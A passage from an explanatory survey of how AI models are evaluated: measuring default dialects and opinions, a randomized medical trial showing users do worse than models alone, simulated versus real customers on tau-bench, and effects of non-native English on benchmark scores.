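2. Look up how frequent each run is in American books (*f*_A) and in British books (*f*_B), using Google Books.
3. Calculate log₂(*f*_A/*f*_B), which is positive for American phrases and negative for British ones.
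4. Multiply the size of this number by |*f*_A − *f*_B| / (*f*_A + *f*_B), so that phrases common to both varieties count for little. Runs containing a listed word count 1.5 times as much.
5. Add up the American and British evidence separately, and classify the text by the larger total.

For example, a phrase three times as common in American books as in British ones adds 1.58 × 0.5, or 0.79, to the American total. One that is twice as common in British books adds 1 × 0.33, or 0.33, to the British total. If a text contained only these two phrases, 70% of the evidence would be American. The method correctly labeled 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC. Its reported error rates imply that it labeled about 10% of the British passages American and 4% of the American ones British.

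Ten models then answered 300 questions from Google searches and 300 from a Reddit forum in about 50 words each. The prompt asked for "English" in one condition and "British English" in the other. Six of the models gave these results, in percent of answers classified as American:

| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
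|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |

Asking for British English made a large difference for the bigger models and very little for the smallest ones, including the British model. The remaining American share is hard to interpret, because an answer about American television may use phrases from American books even if every word has a British spelling. Without British writers' answers to the same questions, we can't tell how low the American share would be in a perfect result. The larger models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow the request better.

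### Putting survey questions to a model

No list of matched pairs exists for opinions, so researchers use survey questions that people have already answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They gave each question to nine models without further context and recorded the probability each model gave each answer letter. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, using the same score that Occhipinti and colleagues later used for annotators, where 1 is a perfect match.

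Two different mismatches can get the same score. Suppose people's answers to a question with four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model with the reverse split, which answers "not at all" most often, scores 0.67. A model that always answers "a great deal" gets the same score, though it gives the most popular answer and leaves out the opinions of the other 60%.

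Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, but only relative to other groups. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals and 0.772 for similarity to very conservative people. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661, so it matched both groups less well, especially the very conservative. One reason is that it often put nearly all the probability on a single answer, such as over 99% on approval of Joe Biden.

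*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. By default, the answers of the one Anthropic model tested were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But even the closest match can still be poor. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make speakers of those languages the closest match.

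Most participants in psychology research come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) compared language models with people on psychological measures. On thinking tasks, the models' resemblance to people fell steeply with a population's distance from WEIRD societies (*r* = −0.70).

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgments with two international surveys. The judgments varied with the language of the prompt, but they still matched responses from WEIRD countries best.

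Tests based on writing tasks produce more varied results. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, using 77 kinds of task such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and favored no single party. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, while Grok differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

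The political middle is a default, because where it lies depends on whose politics one measures. A text that seems moderate in Sweden may seem left-wing in the United States. A model can also average out to the middle by taking one side on half the issues and the other side on the rest.

A default can also consist of what a model leaves out. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) reports on a conference presentation about 14 models, which often omitted religious perspectives when they discussed ethical dilemmas. A multiple-choice survey would not reveal these omissions, because it lists the possible views for the model.

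### Characters nobody described

A request for a story about a doctor leaves the model to choose a name and usually a gender. A picture also needs a face, an age and a skin color, and a picture of a face has no equivalent of the neutral "they". Training data make some choices more likely than others. SigLIP 2's weaker association of random pictures with men suggests that developers can influence these tendencies, although that model matches pictures to text and doesn't generate them.

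Generating text can increase a model's existing skew. Suppose a model gives the doctor in a story a 60% chance of being a man. About six stories in ten will have a male doctor if the program picks continuations in proportion to their probability, but all of them will if it always picks the most likely one. Similarly, a chatbot that only maximizes reward will always give the answer that won 60% of the votes.

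Researchers therefore can't identify a bias from a single story. They need many outputs from the same prompt and a reference to compare them with, such as doctors in the user's country, doctors worldwide, or equal numbers of men and women. The first two preserve some version of the status quo, and the third deliberately departs from it. Counting is harder with pictures because a generated person can't report pronouns or ancestry, as FHIBE's participants could, so researchers have to rely on how the face looks to them or to a classifier.

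### Whether a default opinion is an artifact

Critics of the survey method object that a model may have no stable opinion to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, none of them neutral. Of 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models, 10 instructed the models to pick one of the four answers. Without this instruction, three GPT models and one other never gave a usable answer. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the unusable answers from ten models. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides.

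Small changes in wording also affected GPT-3.5's answers. When the prompt asked it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

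Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five newer models on 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Formatting could therefore make a model appear to move from one country's opinions to another's.

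Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed unequal preferences when it had to favor one of two countries, but when they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that in every comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* still uses forced choices with newer models. It ranks people, companies and countries by making models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose one option from each of thousands of pairs.

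Choosing "no preference" doesn't prove that a model will treat people equally. It may have learned that this is the acceptable answer to a direct question and still favor some applicants when it has to rank them for a job. Forced choice is a reasonable test for products that require a choice, but a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when it would normally present both sides.

Some results are more stable. In the rewording experiment, GPT-3.5's position on the compass moved but always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way politically across different questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and answer orders.

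In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested how stable models' scores are. They gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible courses of action to measure how traditional or secular the models' choices are and how much weight they give to self-expression. Changing the role, topic, language or degree of randomness could shift a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. These results support saying that one model's choices are more secular than another's much more than they support saying that a model is as secular as Sweden, because a different set of scenarios could move it to another country's position.

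Even a stable questionnaire result may not predict what a model writes. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' questionnaire answers were practically uncorrelated with the same models' free-text responses to concrete situations (median correlation 0.04). Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the uses that matter and limiting the conclusions to those uses. The Swedish study comes closer to this than the questionnaires do. The evidence that many models lean toward Western views is fairly consistent, but no study precisely locates a model's default opinion in a way that would hold across uses.

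### Inferring, asking and offering several answers

If one default suits few people, a model could try to infer who is asking and adapt its answer. This requires accurate information about the user's group and a good reason to apply it to that user.

Models are getting better at representing groups, but unevenly. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as in the United States. The model's explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Adding a nationality to the prompt does usually help. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which it improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in later GPT versions.

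Models can understate or exaggerate the differences between groups. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave all countries similar values near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the survey data. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that post-trained models made differences between groups about twice their real size, while models without post-training shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

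Current models are fairly good at judging which way a group's opinion differs from the national figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 such differences. They got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit when they repeated the national figure.

But even perfect knowledge of a group is a poor guide to any one member. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, compared with 50% of the population. A model that assumes every member supports it will be wrong for 40% of them, and will give those people an answer based on a stereotype. Using the group improves the guess by only 10 percentage points.

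Inferring a user's background also raises a privacy problem. Spelling, names and topics can suggest nationality, religion or class, which the user may have chosen not to mention. If the model adapts silently, the user can't notice or correct a wrong guess. A chatbot that treated African American English (AAE) as a sign of less education, as the models in Törnberg's experiment did, could give some people simpler or less complete answers because of their dialect.

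Asking the user avoids most of these problems, and for practical matters one question is often enough. Tax advice depends on the country, and a recipe depends on whether the cook uses grams or cups. A setting that users can see and change would save them from answering the same question repeatedly, but the results for British English show that such a setting works only if the model follows it well. Questions also take time, which matters in an emergency. If a user has chest pain and hasn't said where they are, a chatbot should ask for the country only after telling them to call the local emergency number immediately.

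On contested questions, even accurate information about the user may not be a good reason to change the answer. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adapt to their users' views could increase polarization and create echo chambers. A conservative who asks for arguments about gun control may want the ones they haven't heard. Users who want an answer from a particular tradition, such as Catholic teaching on divorce, can ask for it, so the model doesn't have to guess their religion.

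Offering several answers suits these questions better. *Emulate or Estimate?* found that post-trained models, which exaggerate when they answer as a member of a group, give well-calibrated predictions when asked explicitly how a population's answers are distributed. A chatbot asked about Russian attitudes to unmarried sex could therefore estimate how Russians' views are split, or look up the survey, instead of speaking as a typical Russian. The answer would be longer, and developers would still influence which views it included. On a factual question, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, presenting several views as equally plausible would mislead the user whatever their background.

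## How the users assumed in tests differ from real users

Most benchmarks give a model a well-written question that contains every fact it needs, as if the user were an articulate expert. Benchmark makers rarely state this assumption in their documentation, because they describe their sources in more detail than their target users.

Real users often leave out what matters most. An exam question about a diabetic emergency would mention the diabetes, the missed insulin and the strange breathing. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) imagined how a patient with this problem might begin: "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient may not realize that the diabetes is relevant, so a good answer depends on whether the model asks about it.

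Users may also want different things from what benchmarks test. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had sent to chatbots with the questions in ClimaQA, a climate benchmark. Up to 60% of the benchmark questions asked for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among the real questions. People more often wanted advice or help with writing. But LLMs generated ClimaQA from textbooks, so this comparison is weak evidence about climate benchmarks in general.

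### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether LLMs help people decide what to do about a health problem. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache while out with friends. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

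The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

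Information went missing at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, probably because participants had often told them too little. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Listing fewer conditions also lowered the chance of including a relevant one.

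Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

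Scenario by scenario, each model's accuracy on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to its users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. MedQA doesn't test either of the steps at which information went missing, because its questions already contain the important facts and no patient has to understand the answer and act on it.

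The researchers also tried simulated users, language models that play the human user. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the results for people. Their choices were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

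Simulated patients could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people find difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted lines that predict people's accuracy from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients is also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. Each line uses only ten scenarios, so the slopes are imprecise, but they give little reason to rely on the simulation.

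The trial also offers weak evidence on whether model rankings in tests carry over to real use. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when tested alone, and Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, but GPT-4o's users listed the most. The differences between the three groups of users were fairly small, and three models are too few for a general conclusion.

The trial's participants weren't ill and relayed symptoms from a written description. A person with a real headache can check whether light makes it worse, but may also be too frightened or in too much pain to type clearly. The trial is good evidence that a model's score when tested alone can greatly overstate what its users achieve, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead real patients.

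### Newer models and other medical tests

The models in the trial date from 2024. Newer ones do better on medical tests, but that helps patients only if the models also ask good questions and explain their answers well. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four written cases that begin with vague messages like the one about food poisoning. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

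A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the number of such runs from nine to zero, so part of the problem is easy to correct. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Because the study used four invented cases and no real patients, it shows that these problems can occur but doesn't measure how often.

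The wording of a message can also affect the advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots that advise patients how urgently they need care, cites a study of ChatGPT Health. The tool's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Hua and colleagues report that, in the same study, advice in borderline cases often became less urgent if the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

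Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes more encouraging results from a study at one hospital. The physicians who watched the conversations never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or add something in up to six of them. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear from the study whether the chatbot did better or worse than the usual way of taking a history.

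People with medical training may also benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with an LLM made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a model's suggestions. However, the tasks differed from those in the UK trial, so training may not be the only reason the results differ.

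Microsoft AI's results seem to conflict with the UK trial. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with limited information about a case, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis (Maginative, *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*). *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors solved 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

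These results are compatible with the UK trial's because the two studies test different abilities. Microsoft tested whether a system can decide what to ask and which tests to order when a simulated case supplies the results. In effect, the assumed user is a clinician with access to a laboratory. The UK trial tested whether an untrained person reaches the right conclusion after talking to a model. A system could be much better than doctors at solving simulated cases and still fail a patient who never mentions a missed insulin dose or doesn't believe the answer.

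Models seem to be getting better at gathering information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request the facts of a case one at a time, and more recent models generally scored higher. This test is closer to a consultation than an exam question is, but the models still don't have to deal with a patient who misunderstands what they ask.

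### Simulated customers on tau-bench

Researchers rely on simulated users because they are cheap and always available. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) studies tools that judge how urgently patients need care. In one part of the study, GPT-5.2 ran the tool, simulated the patient and graded the result. People also rated some of the output, which matters because a model may miss the same problem in all three roles.

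The best evidence on simulated users comes from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a customer database. In each of the 165 tasks, a simulated customer of a shop or an airline has a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with different switches. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow company policy and make the right changes. An automatic check then compares the database with the expected result.

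*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators rarely complained when something went wrong, and they tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. The agent in the main experiments was GPT-5.2, and the simulators ranked in largely the same order when the researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

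Zhou and colleagues summarize these differences in an index from 0 to 100. For each behavior, they calculate

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* and *H* are the rates for the simulator and for people. GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore about 48. They average such scores within four kinds of behavior, then average these with measures of how closely the simulator matches people's success rates and ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, got 76.0, while separate groups of people got 92.7 when compared with each other. Because the behavior scores compare overall rates, a simulator could do well on them without reproducing the variety among people.

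In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this variety in conversations about coding and writing. For each task, they took 5,000 real conversations, had simulators pursue the same goals, and sorted all the conversations into 500 types of user behavior. They compared how often each type occurred, using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical. For writing, two sets of real users differed by 0.020, while the closest general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.466. For coding, the figures were 0.028 and 0.246.

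On tau-bench, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favorable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode". This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test which of the simulated users' behaviors make the agent's job easier.

The automatic check also doesn't measure whether the customer is satisfied. People considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may arise because the check accepts only one final state of the database, when other solutions may also be good. But customers can be wrong too, for example when the agent tells them an exchange has gone through and they can't see that it ordered the wrong item.

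### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an agent works equally well for different groups of customers. The researchers chose 18 of tau-bench's shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American English (AAE). Each person had four conversations with an agent built on GPT-4o.

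The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American English (AAE). The gap was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAE speakers. However, the older AAE group had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in each of the other groups.

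This study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because every speaker of African American English (AAE) was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was white. The agent may have misunderstood AAE, as annotators and toxicity classifiers often have, but the study doesn't report how many AAE features the messages contained, and people may write to a shop more formally than they speak.

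Participants caused some of the failures. In 39.0% of conversations with AAE speakers, the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the item, compared with 25.2% for the other American group. The agent may have misunderstood the request, or the participant may have asked for the wrong thing. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people from the whole study, they attributed 62.2% to the user alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. For failed simulated conversations, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studies only simulated failures may therefore focus on the agent's execution and miss misunderstandings that occur with real users.

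Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, compared with 49.2% for American speakers of Standard American English. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant. But each rate is based on only 160 conversations (40 people with four tasks each) and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

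### Whether simulated users inflate scores

An average can look right even when a simulator is wrong about individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also calculated a calibration error,

*E* = *w*₁|*h*₁ − *s*₁| + *w*₂|*h*₂ − *s*₂| + … + *w*₆|*h*₆ − *s*₆|

where *h* and *s* are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at each of six levels of difficulty, and *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose there were only two levels with equal weight. If the agent succeeds 20% and 80% of the time with simulated users and 40% and 60% with people, both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 20 points.

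The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English, so the simulated users predicted the second group's results less accurately. In the youngest age group, it was 18.9 for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the countries. The formula counts every difference as positive, so random differences can't cancel out. With 160 conversations spread over six levels, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 5 points even if the simulated users were perfectly calibrated.

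Another problem is how Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels. They ran each task five times with a simulated user, and the hardest level consists of tasks the agent failed every time. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail five times in a row 17% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the hardest tasks. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks, but the agent might also have succeeded in some of these tasks if they had run more simulations.

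The two tau-bench studies differ on how much simulated users inflate scores. Zhou and colleagues found that the most favorable simulators raised the success rate by about 14 points. Seshadri and colleagues found a difference of about 5 points, with success rates of 50.0% for simulated users and 45.2% for Americans. They had chosen three tasks at each level of simulated-user success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average had to be 50%. The studies also used different agents, tasks and simulators, any of which could explain the different results.

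The size of the inflation also depends on who the real users are. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated average was almost exact for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American English. The choice of simulator also changed the results. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

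A simulator can predict an agent's success rate without sounding like a person. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Such a simulator may be good enough to estimate how often an agent succeeds with customers like those in the study. It would be less suitable for training an agent to deal with frustrated customers.

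### Non-native English and typing errors

Rewriting prompts to include features of non-native English can also make tests more realistic. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started with real requests in Chinese for help with writing. A language model translated each request into several English versions that varied in five respects, including vocabulary, grammar and spelling, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions. The researchers gave 5,000 of them to 34 models with downloadable weights, and another model rated the responses.

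Better-written requests generally got better responses, but the effects were small. Improving one aspect of the writing by one point raised the response's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times as large. The effects can add up for someone whose English is weak in several respects. But models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, which is reassuring for someone who wants help with an email.

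One of the largest effects came from "content", which measures how relevant and well developed the ideas in a request are. A vague request gives a model less information in any language, so this effect may have little to do with non-native English. The ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.55 between the rating model's scores and those of two people. Real learners may also write differently from a model imitating them.

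A Harvard team found much larger effects on some tests. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used one program to rewrite six benchmarks in beginner's English, with features typical of speakers of eight languages, and another to add typing errors. These are the results for the two strongest models on three of the benchmarks, in percent and averaged over the eight languages:

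| Benchmark and model | Original | Beginner's English | Severe typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions), GPT-5.2 | 78.4 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
| IFEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 55.5 |
| AlpacaFarm (wins against a reference answer), GPT-5.2 | 92.2 | 85.8 | 91.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.2 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

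The effects range from under 1 point to over 25, depending on the model and the task. Beginner's English hardly affected DeepSeek's ability to follow instructions but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. Severe typing errors affected instruction following much more than MMLU scores. One reason may be that IFEval's instructions contain exact requirements, which a typing error can make unreadable.

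People who write in a second language also make typing errors, so the researchers tested the two together. On MMLU, the combination lowered GPT-5.2's score by 19.7 points on average, almost the sum of the drops of 15.3 and 4.9 that the two caused separately. The paper's text describes a combined effect well below the sum for this model, but its accuracy figures don't support that.

The rewriting itself may account for some of the largest drops. If a program limits a law or physics question to beginner's English, it may remove the term on which the answer depends, and a person would then get the question wrong too. The program is meant to preserve meaning, but Liu and colleagues don't report asking people to answer the rewritten questions. Without that check, we can't tell how much of a 15-point drop comes from the model's difficulty with non-native English and how much from changes in the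 questions' meaning.

### Better simulators and smaller human trials

Developers could reply that simulated users will improve and that testing every new model with people is impractical. Adam Mahdi, a senior author on the medical trial, argues that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026). But developers replace models much faster than companies replace medicines. The trial's last conversations took place in October 2024, and newer models were already in use when the paper came out 16 months later.

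Collecting the conversations took less time and money than this delay suggests. Bean and colleagues did it in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in total. That total excludes the researchers' and doctors' time and the cost of the software, but a company with millions of users could easily afford a similar test. Trials with real patients are more expensive and need medical supervision, as in Google's hospital study.

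Attempts to improve simulators have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini to make it behave more like the people they had observed. Some behaviors became more realistic, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated users to be less polite. This reduced the calibration error for AAE speakers by 4.9 points and increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. It also changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks, so some of the change in error may come from the new grouping.

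Telling the simulator where the customer lives didn't reliably help either. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The same approach raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points and hardly changed it for Nigerians.

Combining simulators may be more promising. Mehri and colleagues found that pairs of simulators with complementary behavior came closer to the range of real users' behavior than either did alone. They also found that larger models weren't always better at imitating users. On coding, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one, so developers can't assume that more capable models will solve the problem.

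Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. Neither tau-bench study had people test several agents, so neither can show whether Hardt's argument for rankings applies to simulated users. If the order holds, developers could choose between agents mostly by simulation and use the human tests to estimate actual success rates.

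The smaller set of tasks would still need a varied group of people. Zhou and colleagues drew their participants from a mostly English-speaking population in the United States. Seshadri and colleagues compared dialects, ages and countries but not disabled and nondisabled users, so their results don't show how well an agent serves someone who dictates messages or uses a screen reader. They also had the most trouble recruiting older AAE speakers, the group for whom the agent succeeded least often. A quick test with whoever is easiest to recruit could miss the people simulated users represent worst.

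## Evaluation designed with the people affected

Testing a system with a more varied group of people shows how well it serves them, but researchers usually still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. Participatory evaluation gives some of those decisions to the people affected, though how much they decide varies widely between projects.

### Degrees of participation

| What people do | What they decide | Example |
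|---|---|---|
| Supply data | Often nothing, and they may not know they are involved | Photographers whose web pictures are in ImageNet |
| Rate outputs | Which outputs are better, under someone else's rules | The raters in DICES |
| Write the criteria | What counts as a good output | Blind people who list what a picture of a guide cane must show |
| Control the test and its use | What to test, who may use the results, and what happens after a failure | An imagined patients' group that can keep a chatbot out of a hospital until it passes |

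Researchers disagree about whether supplying data is participation. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, count it as a form of work, and argue that companies should ask for consent, let people opt out and offer to pay them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, object that people can't participate without knowing they are doing so. Adding more people to a dataset can also harm those already under heavy surveillance, which Denton and colleagues call "predatory inclusion".

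Paid raters know they are taking part, but they seldom choose the questions. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 AI practitioners in India, and found that the interests and priorities of people higher up dictated the annotators' work.

Suppose people in Kerala, a state in southern India, use a form to rate pictures of a traditional racing boat for sharpness and realism. The form has no place to report that the stern has the wrong shape, so adding more raters wouldn't reveal the error. Hiring local raters makes the answers better informed but doesn't change the questions. Rating can still be part of a participatory project if the affected people have decided what a high rating means. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes another approach, annotation in participatory workshops.

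### Rubrics for canes, drums and racing boats

A rubric is a list of grading criteria, like those the physicians wrote for HealthBench. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed rubrics with 27 people for grading pictures of six objects. Ten of the participants were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, nine were from Tamil Nadu, and eight were from Kerala, both states in India.

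The British group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed a board game, the pallanguzhi, and a drum, the mridangam. The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. The method had four steps:

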